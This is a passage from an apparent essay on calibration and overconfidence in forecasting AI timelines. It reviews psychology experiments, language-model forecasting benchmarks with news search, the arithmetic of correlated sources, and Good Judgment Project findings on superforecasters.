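| Ulcers | 58.5% → 76.3% | 59.9% → 70.2% | 1.4 → −6.1 |
| Share prices | 44.1% → 49.3% | 67.1% → 64.3% | 23.0 → 15.0 |
| Horse races | 39.1% → 41.5% | 65.1% → 60.3% | 26.0 → 18.8 |
| Children's drawings | 52.3% → 54.1% | 67.7% → 66.7% | 15.4 → 12.6 |
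| Drawings, with a warning | 45.6% → 57.7% | 62.7% → 63.1% | 17.1 → 5.4 |

The handwriting and ulcer results surprised the researchers, who had chosen tasks they thought nobody could learn. Studying ten labelled handwriting samples for five minutes raised accuracy from little better than chance to 77%. Confidence rose by ten points, which the gain in accuracy fully justified. On the shares, races and drawings, people learned little or nothing from seeing the answers and did not become more confident.

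Fischhoff and Slovic concluded that studying solved problems neither increased nor decreased overconfidence. Their figures can be read slightly more favourably, since the group that saw the answers was less overconfident on all six tasks in the table. But some of the differences are small, and the groups may have differed from the start because people's assignment depended on which date and time suited them. The results at least don't support the fear that a little learning makes people more overconfident.

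The larger problem was that people were too confident before they had learned anything. Those who saw no answers averaged about 65% confidence on almost every task, whether or not they had any ability at it. In the racing task they were 65% confident but right 39% of the time, when guessing would have been right 33% of the time. After a half-hour lesson on reading share charts, people made up elaborate rules for predicting prices, but their predictions were no better than a coin toss.

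In another experiment, the researchers asked people to predict the next election winner from the past votes of individual districts. The results were randomly generated, so there was no pattern to find. Depending on the version of the task, the typical participant still gave odds of between 2 to 1 and 5 to 1 that their prediction was right (67% to 83% confidence). The highest confidence came from people who had not seen who won the earlier elections.

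For the last task in the table, the researchers warned participants that it might be impossible to tell European from Asian children's drawings and invited them to answer 50% every time if they felt completely unsure. The warning helped a little, lowering average confidence by about five points, but only six of the 76 participants answered 50% every time.

Fischhoff and Slovic think that even slight familiarity with a task gives people plenty of ideas about how to do it, and that people assume these ideas are correct without testing them. Some participants may have used a circular test, picking out the handwriting that looked American, noticing what those samples had in common, and taking this as proof that they knew what American handwriting looks like. An analyst could likewise use a theory to choose the clearest signs of fast AI progress, then count those signs as evidence for the theory.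 Fischhoff and Slovic also warned that people who start out overconfident may stop gathering information too early.

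## When more information helps, and when sources overlap

Fischhoff and Slovic's warning about stopping too early matters only if further information can help, and in several experiments it did. In *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, Peterson and Pitz (1986) varied how much people knew about a set of similar quantities before predicting them. Some people gave a single best estimate. Others gave a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the true value lay below it and a 5% chance that it lay above.

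The prediction ranges were too narrow, as they usually are, but people with more information were less overconfident. They made more accurate predictions and gave wider ranges. People who knew less gave more extreme estimates and seemed more certain of them.

This may be because someone who knows a single striking fact has nothing to weigh against it. An analyst who has seen one steeply rising chart of AI progress can extend the line to get a date. After reading about tests on which progress is slower, the analyst has reason to move the date and widen the range around it. Timeline forecasts are often ranges too, so an analyst who goes from "2028 to 2032" to "2028 to 2040" after a month of reading is less confident and may well be better calibrated.

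### People who choose how long to look

Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, tested whether some kinds of people gather more information and whether doing so helps them. They focused on actively open-minded thinking, a disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and to revise that view, which tournament researchers also measured in their best forecasters. They compared it with three other traits: enjoying mental effort, persevering towards goals, and wanting the best option when a good one would do.

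In the first study, 183 American adults did four short tasks online. Each task showed a few dozen objects of three or four kinds, such as coloured balls, for four seconds at a time, and people could look as many times as they liked. They then said which kind was most common, rated their confidence and gave an 80% range for the total number of objects.

People looked 5.7 times on average. Those who looked more often were better at picking the most common kind (a correlation of 0.42), and their ranges contained the true total more often (0.31). They were also more confident in their choices (0.25), and their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better. Open-mindedness was the only one of the four traits that predicted both how often people looked and how well they did, though only modestly. By itself it accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people looked, 3% in correct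 choices and 8% in accurate ranges.

Careful people might both look longer and count better, so these correlations can't prove that looking longer helped. In the second study, Haran and colleagues randomly assigned 220 people to see the objects two, five or eight times.

| Looks | Accuracy (hit rate) | Confidence | Expected Brier score | 80% ranges that held the true total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
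| 2 | 61.0% | 55.7% | 0.241 | 40.6% |
| 5 | 71.7% | 63.7% | 0.209 | 41.3% |
| 8 | 71.0% | 70.1% | 0.206 | 36.8% |

The expected scores (lower is better) assume that everyone attached the group's average confidence to every choice. Going from two looks to five raised accuracy by 11 points and confidence by eight. Going from five to eight raised confidence by another six points but didn't raise accuracy, possibly because people were getting tired. That second step looks just like the handicappers' result, but it did no harm here, because extra confidence without extra accuracy is a problem only for people who are already confident enough. People who had looked five times were underconfident by eight points, and those who had looked eight times were about as confident as they should have been.

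However often people looked, their 80% ranges contained the true total only about 40% of the time. The same information could therefore improve one kind of judgment and leave another just as overconfident.

Open-mindedness did not predict accuracy when everyone saw a fixed number of screens. Haran and colleagues conclude that open-minded people did better in the first study because they gathered more information, not because they used it better. But the other half of open-mindedness, willingness to revise an opinion, had little chance to matter because nobody in these tasks started with one.

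### When the facts favour the wrong team

Every look at the screen was equally informative, which is rarely true of forecasting. In their third study, Haran and colleagues asked 200 people to predict the winners of ten professional American football games from a past season. Before each prediction, people could click to see up to ten facts about the teams, such as their records, recent results and injuries. The ten most accurate forecasters won small cash prizes.

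People asked for only about two facts per game. On average, they got 5.65 games out of ten right with 71% confidence, so they were overconfident by 14 points. People who gathered more facts did better on the six games won by the team with the better record (a correlation of 0.31), but considerably worse on the four won by the weaker team (−0.50). These effects would roughly offset each other, so the people who asked for the most facts probably picked no more winners overall than the others.

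Open-minded people again gathered more information, and their predictions followed it more closely. This helped them when the better team won and tended to hurt them when it lost. Haran and colleagues therefore conclude that open-minded thinkers are more likely to be accurate to the extent that the available information predicts the outcome.

Four upsets in ten games is normal for the league, so the facts were predictive on average. Someone who always backed the team with the better record would have got six right, slightly more than the typical participant. But nobody could have identified the four upsets beforehand. A person who bets on hundreds of games can rely on facts that predict the winner 60% of the time, provided their confidence stays near 60%. An AI forecaster who cares about one milestone gets only one result, which could go against the evidence even if all the reading was sensible.

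### Language models with and without the news

Language models suit this sort of experiment because researchers can ask the same model the same question with and without news articles, and the model need not remember its first answer. Repetition therefore can't explain a change in confidence, as it might have for Oskamp's judges. Models don't read exactly as people do, but the results show how much useful information the news contains and how a reader can misuse it.

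Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four now-old models, including GPT-5, on 150 questions from forecasting sites. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 64% without news and 62% with up to ten news snippets per question. The effect varied widely by subject. With news, average accuracy rose from 47% to 59% on finance but fell from 68% to 58% on technology and from 63% to 49% on entertainment. Each subject had only 25 questions, so a ten-point change amounts to two or three questions per model.

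Some mistakes came from the news the models read. One question was whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model correctly answered no, with 85% confidence. After reading headlines about a likely rise above that level, it answered yes with 65% confidence, although no such tariff had taken effect. Another model changed its forecast on a question about MATS, an academic programme, because of snippets about a trucking show with the same acronym.

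Karkar and Chopra's probability scores are less reliable than their accuracy figures. They report that GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitical questions right without news but had a Brier score of 0.40. The worst possible score at that accuracy is 0.34, which would mean giving 50% to every correct answer and 100% to every wrong one. The models probably sometimes reported their confidence in "no" when the scoring required the probability of "yes".

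Searches can also reveal the answer in experiments on past events. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) ran searches on 60 questions after the outcomes were known, asking for pages published before the event. Results from the search service Exa very nearly revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions. Karkar and Chopra also used Exa and removed the late articles they noticed, but any they missed would have made the news look more useful than it was.

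Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by saving search results while the questions were still open. Starting on 14 September 2026, they collected results every two days for 150 questions from prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events. After 144 of the questions were settled, they scored each model's last forecast before the event.

| Forecaster | Brier score, no search results | Brier score, with search results | Accuracy, with search results |
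|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 | 64.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 | 66.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.266 | 0.208 | 65.3% |
| Market price | – | 0.176 | 71.9% |

Without search results, every model scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. With search results, every model beat that score, though among the four models in the main comparison, the gain was statistically reliable only for GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini. The market price scored better than all of the models.

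Tao and colleagues also found that the average forecast of the four main models was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution. Where the models did much worse than the market, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. This ratio is approximate because a language model that knew the outcomes judged the causes. Different information would have helped the models more than lower confidence. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception, since events it considered about 5% likely happened 38% of the time.

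As in the football study, the models' performance depended on which way the evidence pointed. They slightly beat the market when the evidence pointed towards the eventual outcome. All of their disadvantage came from cases where the evidence was mixed or pointed the wrong way.

### More of the same reading

The first batch of search results helped these models, but later batches added little. More than 40% of the web addresses in each new collection had not appeared before, yet the models' scores stayed roughly flat as the events approached. Gemini did no better when it reread everything collected so far than when it kept short notes, and it had to read twice as much. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) reports a similar result for smaller models. Giving them the whole sequence of news updates instead of only the latest one did not consistently bring their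 revisions closer to those of human forecasters, and often made the larger of these models worse at revising in the right direction.

How much a search helps also depends on whether there is anything useful to find. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a small forecasting model got 86% to 94% of questions right when its news passages mentioned the correct answer, but only about 30% when they did not. Some of that gap may exist because reporters are more likely to mention an outcome in advance when it is easy to predict.

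In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) tested nine fairly small models on 216 prediction markets, letting them search archived Reddit discussions from before each outcome. Searching improved the Brier scores of eight models. This result probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers kept only markets for which an automated check, given the outcome, had found strong evidence in the archive.

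Even on these favourable questions, searching made forecasts worse on some topics, most of all entertainment. Many entertainment questions were about whether a particular song would top the American chart that week. Most songs never do, so a model that didn't search and stayed near the base rate was usually right. The models that searched found fans' excitement about almost any plausible song and treated it as evidence. Ye and colleagues saw a smaller version of the same problem in questions about technology and AI. Searching also made forecasts worse on balance for markets that had been open for a long time, perhaps because more speculation about them had built up.

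One model in this study, Llama-3.1-8B, shows why researchers should report accuracy and probability scores separately. Searching lowered its accuracy from 66% to 60%, but the model was less sure of its mistakes, and its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.230.

### Confidence in the course of a search

Most of these studies compare forecasts before and after reading but don't report confidence separately. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) recorded both during the research in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. They trained two versions of a model to pause periodically, write down their findings and state a current probability, then compared the first and last records on three sets of questions.

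Average confidence rose in all six comparisons, and the Brier score improved in five. On a set of 126 prediction-market questions, one version's score improved from 0.177 to 0.147 while its confidence rose by less than two points. In the remaining comparison, on 229 questions from another test, the other version's confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183. That change is small enough to be chance, but the added confidence brought no visible benefit. A reader who saw only the confidence figures could not have identified the set of questions on which research had not helped, and might even have picked the prediction-market set, because confidence rose much less there.

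Some of the improvement may have come from copying. In both cases that Chai and colleagues describe in detail, the model found the market's price for the event and moved its forecast towards it. In one of them, though, the model also found a good reason in the rules to be much less confident. It first gave a 98% chance that Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a certain week, after finding that the share price had already been higher. Then it read the rules, realised that the earlier price might not count, saw that the market favoured "no", and lowered its forecast to 45%. The share price did not reach $188 under those rules.

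Models can also rely too heavily on their early conclusions. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) had models forecast 330 events between January and March 2026 as news articles arrived each day. GPT-5.5's final top answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 18% when no new articles arrived. The questions weren't multiple choice, so 25% is far better than it sounds. But when the same model forecast each question from scratch one day before the answer was due, with access to the same news, it got 31% right. The model may have done better partly because it could focus on one question at a time, but Goel and colleagues also saw models make overconfident mistakes because they treated their own earlier notes as established fact.

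In another test, every model started with the weakest model's poor forecasts. None recovered enough to do better than making no forecasts at all, even though feedback showed that their scores were bad. An easy precaution for an analyst is to occasionally make a new forecast without looking at the old one, then compare the two.

Training a model on outcomes can improve its calibration while reducing how much it searches. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 2,100 settled questions, with rewards based on the Brier score. Its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, partly because it stopped repeating searches that had returned nothing, and its calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and how often events happened) fell by 31%. Its Brier score was still only 0.254, about what it would have got by answering 50% every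 time, so the training had mainly reduced its overconfidence. That was still useful on these questions, because none of the four larger models they tested did better.

### The arithmetic of overlapping sources

A reader can also become overconfident without misreading anything, by treating sources that share errors as independent. Suppose an analyst averages estimates from n sources of the year a milestone will arrive. Each estimate has a typical error of s years (its standard deviation), and the errors of any two sources have a correlation of r. The errors are unrelated when r is 0 and identical when r is 1.

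The variance of the average, which is the square of its typical error, is the sum of n individual variances and n(n − 1) shared terms, divided by n²:

(n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²) / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Each source's error behaves as if it had a private part, with variance (1 − r)s², and a part common to all the sources, with variance r·s². Private errors tend to cancel when n sources are averaged, and they cancel more as n grows. The common part remains, so the variance of the average can never fall below r·s². An analyst who assumes that the sources are independent treats all of the error as private and takes the variance to be s²/n.

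If each source has a typical error of six years and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of sixteen sources has an error variance of 36 × (0.5 + 0.5/16), or about 19.1, which makes its typical error about 4.4 years. A reader who assumes the errors are independent would divide six by the square root of sixteen and get 1.5 years.

If the errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range extends 1.28 typical errors to each side of the average. A reader whose average date is 2035 would therefore state a range of roughly 2033 to 2037, but the correct range would be about 2029 to 2041. The narrower range will contain the true date only about 34% of the time.

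| Sources read | True error (years) | Error the reader believes | How often the stated 80% range holds the truth | Equivalent independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 80% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 58% | 1.6 |
| 16 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 34% | 1.9 |
| 64 | 4.3 | 0.75 | 18% | 2.0 |

In this example, reading more never makes the estimate worse. Going from four sources to 64 cuts the typical error slightly, from 4.7 years to 4.3, but the reader believes it has fallen to a quarter of what it was. Oskamp and Slovic found much the same pattern, with confidence rising while accuracy barely changed. Here it appears even though the reader has understood every source correctly and favours no particular conclusion.

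The last column shows how many independent sources would give an equally good average. This number is 1 divided by (r + (1 − r)/n), and it can never exceed 1/r. If the correlation r is 0.5, the average of an unlimited number of sources is only as good as the average of two independent ones. Nobody knows the right correlation for writing about AI, but even a much lower one matters. At 0.2, sixteen sources are equivalent to four independent ones, and the reader's 80% range contains the true value 48% of the time.

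Overlap has an even larger effect on yes/no questions, because each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds. Suppose a new chart is twice as likely if AI research will be automated by 2030 as if it won't (a likelihood ratio of 2). Someone who starts at 50% should move to 67%. If they then read five articles about the chart and treat each as separate evidence, they double the odds five more times and end up above 98%.

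### Many articles, few sources

Sixteen articles about AI timelines can share one origin. A laboratory announces a result, or METR adds a point to its time-horizon chart, and within days news stories, newsletters, podcasts and revised forecasts all rely on it. If the measurement is too high, they are all likely to be wrong in the same direction. Costa's audit, which relied mostly on METR, shows that this can happen even in a collection meant to cover the field broadly.

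Analysts can correct for overlap by counting original estimates rather than articles. Suppose twelve of the sixteen articles repeat one estimate, the other four each give an independent one, and each of the five estimates has a typical error of six years. Averaging the articles gives the repeated estimate three quarters of the weight and produces a typical error of 4.6 years. Averaging the five estimates equally reduces that error to 2.7 years. In this case, grouping the articles by original estimate improves the forecast itself as well as the confidence attached to it.

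Researchers have started to build this step into forecasting systems. Tao and colleagues merge near-duplicate search results before passing them to a model, so that repeated coverage does not count as extra evidence. Chai and colleagues trained their models with a marking scheme that has 15 criteria, one of which rewards not counting related reports as independent support. Their better-scoring model gave more than 90% confidence to 26 forecasts in the prediction-market set and was right on all of them, but little of that result can be attributed to this one criterion.

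Merging similar texts catches copied news stories but misses two analysts who describe the same chart in different words. It also misses forecasts that use different data but share an assumption, such as that the recent trend will continue. To find these overlaps, a reader has to identify what each forecast depends on and which other forecasts would also be wrong if that were false.

Agreement between sources can therefore be weak evidence. Tao and colleagues tested four models from different companies, but all four read the same search results. As each event approached, their forecasts moved closer together without becoming more accurate, and the average of the four was no better than the best single model. An analyst who saw them converge could easily have thought the answer was becoming clearer.

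### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the sources' early and late errors cancel out over many questions, but the sources may share a constant bias. If all sixteen sources in the example also lean three years late, the typical error of their average rises from 4.4 to about 5.3 years, and the reader's 80% range contains the true value only 27% of the time. Readers can detect a shared bias only by comparing the sources with outcomes, not with each other, so Todd's finding that most forecasters had underestimated recent progress is useful despite the short period it covers.

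The example also gives every source the same quality and weight. In practice, one careful study may deserve more weight than ten comments on it. Correlations will also vary, with some pairs of sources almost identical and others nearly independent. An analyst will usually learn more from a source that relies on different data, even if it is somewhat worse, than from another good article on the same chart.

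Sources help most when they correct each other. If one tends to be too early when another is too late, their errors are negatively correlated and partly cancel. If each source has a typical error of six years and the correlation is −0.5, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of three years, compared with 4.2 if the errors were independent. A critic who finds a mistake in a benchmark is even more useful, because the correction removes part of the error shared by every article that relied on the benchmark. Averaging the critic's article with the other fifteen would lose most of that benefit.

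Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, combined forecasts from several runs of an AI system. A simple average worked well. Asking a model to read all the forecasts and choose a final number worked considerably worse, because the model gave outliers too much weight. They got better results by telling the model to find where the forecasts disagreed and run new searches to resolve those disagreements, often by looking up a base rate or checking a factual claim.

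## Confidence and accuracy over three years of geopolitical forecasts

Most people in these experiments made their predictions in a single session and seldom learned how well they had done. Forecasting tournaments offer much better conditions. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a series of tournaments on world events. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* describes the goal as making intelligence forecasts much more accurate by finding better ways to collect and combine many people's judgments. Five research groups competed, and after two years the Good Judgment Project, which included the psychologist Philip Tetlock, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

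*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, made by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. Confidence and accuracy rose together, and the gap between them stayed small. The paper cites Oskamp's study of psychologists as the contrary result.

### How the tournament worked

The forecasters were volunteers, and 63% had a master's degree or a PhD. They earned $150 or $250 for completing a year, yet most spent several hours a week reading news and researching their questions. IARPA chose questions that mattered to US policy, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. It left out questions whose answers it considered more than 90% certain. Questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and forecasters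 could revise their forecasts as often as they liked.

Moore and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and to receive an hour's training or none. The training text, which is in the paper's supplement, told trainees to start from the base rate, adjust for trends and the passage of time, average different opinions, consult statistical models and watch for their own biases. Trainees also answered 30 true-or-false questions, rated their confidence in each answer and found out how well calibrated they were. Team members shared information and criticised each other's reasoning, but they did not have to agree on a forecast.

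On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and that outcome occurred 63.3% of the time. They were overconfident by about two percentage points, compared with an average of nine in the earlier research that Juslin and colleagues reviewed. These forecasters did not include the superforecasters, the top performers whom the project put into separate teams.

| Group | Confidence | Accuracy (hit rate) | Overconfidence |
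|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Among people working alone, training cut overconfidence by more than half, mainly by making them less confident. The benefit lasted for the rest of the forecasting year. Joining a team raised the hit rate by about two points and confidence by only about one.

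The researchers randomly assigned reading about how to forecast, but not how much people read about the subjects of the questions. The team results come closest to a test of extra information, since team members could see what the others had found, and they suggest that the extra information helped. But teams also received advice on how to challenge each other, and their members answered fewer questions (about 59 to 67 each in the second year, compared with 73 to 83 for people working alone), so they may have been choosing questions they found easier.

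### Forecasts made with complete certainty

The average gap was small, but one group of forecasts was much worse. In 7.8% of cases, people said they were completely certain, and they were right only 84% of the time. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true more often, 90% of the time. If the people who claimed certainty had said 84% instead, their expected Brier score on those forecasts would have improved from 0.16 to about 0.13.

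Extreme forecasts did worst when people made them soon after a question opened. Moore and colleagues compare these forecasters to batters who swing for a home run and risk striking out. The training had warned against extreme forecasts because they can improve the Brier score only slightly. Moving from 90% to 99% improves the score by about 0.01 if the forecast is right and worsens it by 0.17 if it is wrong.

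On the second year's yes/no questions, 61% of forecasters claimed certainty at least once. The equivalent in AI forecasting would be giving a milestone a 0% or 100% chance of arriving by a date several years away.

### More reading, or less time left

In the first month of the tournament, average confidence was 59.0% and the hit rate was 57.0%. In the last month of the third year, the figures were 76.4% and 76.1%. Moore and colleagues warn that the questions had changed, so three years of reading and practice may not explain the rise in both. One important difference, suggested by the question list in their supplement, is that every question was new in September 2011, while most of those still open in April 2014 closed within a few weeks.

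Moore and colleagues therefore also tracked confidence and accuracy while each question was open. Both rose steadily as the closing day approached, and confidence was always slightly higher than accuracy. This comparison is fairer, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of reading, because questions usually get easier as they near their close.

Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within five months, and the risk stays constant. A forecaster reads nothing and only checks whether the event has happened yet.

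| Time left, if the event has not happened | Chance that it still will | Confidence in "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Five months | 20% | 80% |
| Two and a half months | 11% | 89% |
| One month | 4% | 96% |

Across many such questions, "no" would be correct for 96% of those still open with a month left. The forecaster has become 16 points more confident and is still perfectly calibrated, without learning anything about the subject. The training text includes a similar example, a question about a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea. Many of the best forecasters sensibly lowered their probabilities as the weeks passed, then scored badly when a Chinese fishing captain killed a South Korean coast guard officer in December 2011.

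Time alone probably can't explain the whole rise in accuracy. Moore and colleagues counted back from the day each question closed. If the event happened early, the question closed that day, so questions that closed early stay in the averages until the end. On that measure, someone who always answered "no" in the example would have a hit rate of 80% throughout. The real hit rate rose, so people were probably replacing wrong answers with right ones. Some would have switched because of news, and others because a deadline was close and nothing had happened.

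Even the part that came from news is weak evidence about how much to read. A poll taken a week before an election is usually a better guide than one taken three months before, so a person who reads one article late may forecast better than someone who read fifty early. A proper test would compare people who answered the same question on the same day after reading different amounts, but Moore and colleagues did not make that comparison. Someone whose confidence in "no AGI by the end of 2027" rises during 2027 faces the same ambiguity, because some of that rise should happen without any reading.

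### Good calibration can hide poor updating

Forecasters can be well calibrated and still update poorly on what they read. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the extreme case of someone who forgets all earlier evidence and reports only what the latest item implies. If that person interprets each item correctly, their forecasts will be well calibrated but will keep swinging back and forth.

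Augenblick and Rabin detect this by comparing how far a person's probabilities move with how much uncertainty the moves remove. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who updates correctly, movement equals the uncertainty removed, on average. A forecaster who jumps straight from 50% to 100% moves 0.25 and removes 0.25 of uncertainty. One who goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50%, up to 80% again and then to 100% moves 0.31 to remove the same 0.25. One such path could easily be a reasonable response to conflicting news, but a person whose movement regularly exceeds the uncertainty removed is changing their mind too much.

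Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project on nearly 300 events and found that the forecasts moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Either overreacting to new evidence or giving too little weight to prior knowledge would produce this pattern. An analyst who keeps old forecasts can run the same calculation, but a handful of AI questions would give only a rough answer.

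### Expertise added little

Moore and colleagues also asked people to rate their own expertise on each question they answered. These ratings are a closer proxy for subject knowledge than time is, and they had little relation to accuracy, calibration or Brier scores. However, people who gave themselves the highest rating seemed more likely to claim complete certainty.

Self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge, which could explain part of this. In the second year, forecasters ranked their expertise against that of others answering the same question by placing themselves in one of five equal groups. Their average should have been 3, but it was 2.44, so they underrated their relative expertise while slightly overrating their forecasts. Moore and colleagues suggest that people can tell when they know more than they did last month, but find it harder to judge whether they know more than someone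 else. That might explain why confidence followed accuracy over time while self-rated expertise did not.

Tetlock had already found something similar using professional credentials. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from political experts on questions inside and outside their own fields, mostly looking one to five years ahead. On the whole, the experts did no better in their own fields. They were also overconfident: in the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock's conclusion that the predictive value of extra knowledge starts to diminish "disconcertingly quickly". Knowing a little about a region helped, but a leading specialist was no better at interpreting events there than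 an attentive newspaper reader.

People have often overstated this result. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, point out that the book did not show that experts do no better than chance, and that it had no data on forecasts beyond five years. They went back to forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, which looked up to 25 years ahead. One set was about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and confirm it with a test, and the other was about which countries' borders would change.

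On nuclear weapons, the specialists did clearly better, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for the others. Both groups were well calibrated, but the specialists had twice the resolution, meaning they were better at telling which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, which is no real difference.

Tetlock and colleagues are cautious about these results because only 15 people counted as nuclear specialists and nine as border specialists. The nuclear result also depends heavily on three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), the only ones on the list that met the definition. Still, knowing more about the subject improved the nuclear forecasts over a period as long as many AI timelines. Tetlock and colleagues had expected expertise to help on both topics, so AI specialists can't assume in advance that their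 expertise will help.

### What AI timelines lack

The tournament's forecasters worked under conditions that someone forecasting AI can only partly reproduce.

| | Good Judgment Project | One person's AI timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for an answer | Usually under a year, 114 days on average | Often years, sometimes decades |
| Number of questions | About 65 per forecaster, on varied subjects | A few, mostly dependent on the same trend |
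| Scores | Updated each time a question closed, after the first ten | None until a date passes or a milestone arrives |
| Comparison with others | Leaderboards throughout the year | Usually informal |

Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that regular feedback was important, but their results give only mixed support. Forecasters were well calibrated from the start, and those with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one. Perhaps knowing that someone would score their forecasts made people careful from the first day. The website may also have helped by requiring people to give every possible outcome a probability and make the total 100%. Someone forecasting AI timelines can copy that format, and the hour of training, without waiting for any milestone to be reached.

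Another difference is that the volunteers had little to gain from bold claims, whereas an expert who writes books or appears in the media may benefit from sounding sure. Many people who publish AI timelines are more like the expert in this respect.

Moore and colleagues report that the experts in Tetlock's earlier research, who had neither training nor prompt feedback, were overconfident by 12 points on average. They were overconfident by only about three points on short-term forecasts outside their own fields, similar to forecasters in the tournament, but by more than 20 points on long-term forecasts within their own fields. An AI researcher who predicts when AI research will be automated is making a forecast of the latter kind.

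## How superforecasters search for and use information

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were well calibrated on average, but some were consistently much more accurate than others. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) reports that about 70% of superforecasters, the top 2% each year, kept that status the next year. It also reports that superforecasters predicting events 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters predicting 100 days ahead. The ordinary forecasters had 200 more days of news, so the superforecasters' advantage can't have come simply from having more material available. The superforecasters may have searched harder for useful material, or made better use of what they found.

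### What accurate forecasters did more of

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, compared the accuracy of 743 volunteers with their behaviour during the first two years and their scores on tests they took beforehand. They left out the superforecasters, but including them did not change the results.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 |
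| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Reasoning test (Raven's matrices) | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge, first and second test | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Training | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Number of questions attempted | −0.07 (not significant) |

How often people updated their forecasts was the best single predictor of their accuracy, accounting for about 24% of the variation. The average was only 1.6 forecasts per question, so the typical volunteer seldom returned to a question. Time spent on a question accounted for about 9%. The average time is unclear because the paper's text gives it as 3.6 minutes, while a table labels the same figure as seconds. The time a question was open could also include reading, arguing with teammates or taking a break.

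Neither measure records what people read. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, which describes another 2015 paper by Mellers's group, reports that members of the elite teams were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. They had unusually good teammates, so some of this behaviour may be a result of becoming a superforecaster rather than a cause.

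Tetlock has claimed that commitment to updating and self-improvement predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence does. Kokotajlo (2019), in a blog post accompanying the AI Impacts page, could not find the data behind this claim or a definition of the trait. In Mellers and colleagues' figures, updating correlates with accuracy about twice as strongly as the most predictive intelligence test does.

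### Frequent, small revisions

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) distinguished how often people update their forecasts from how far they move them. They studied 515 volunteers who worked alone, using 481 questions from all four years of the tournament. On average, these volunteers made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points when they changed their minds. The researchers measured people's updating habits on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half.

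The table splits the volunteers at the median for each habit. It halves the paper's Brier scores, which run from 0 to 2, so that answering 50% to a yes/no question scores 0.25.

| Revisions | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 0.216 | 0.012 | 0.087 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.197 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| Large and frequent | 0.187 | 0.007 | 0.112 |
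| Small and frequent | 0.146 | 0.001 | 0.147 |

People who made small, frequent revisions did best on every measure. About 85% of their lead over the worst group came from resolution.

Updating often and updating in small steps seem to reflect different strengths. Frequent updaters logged in more often and clicked on more of the news links on the tournament website. They also knew more about politics and scored higher on actively open-minded thinking. Their first forecasts were no better than other people's, but their last ones were much better. People who updated in small steps clicked on no more news than others and logged in less often. They did better on reasoning tests and were already more accurate on their first forecasts, so they had less to correct later.

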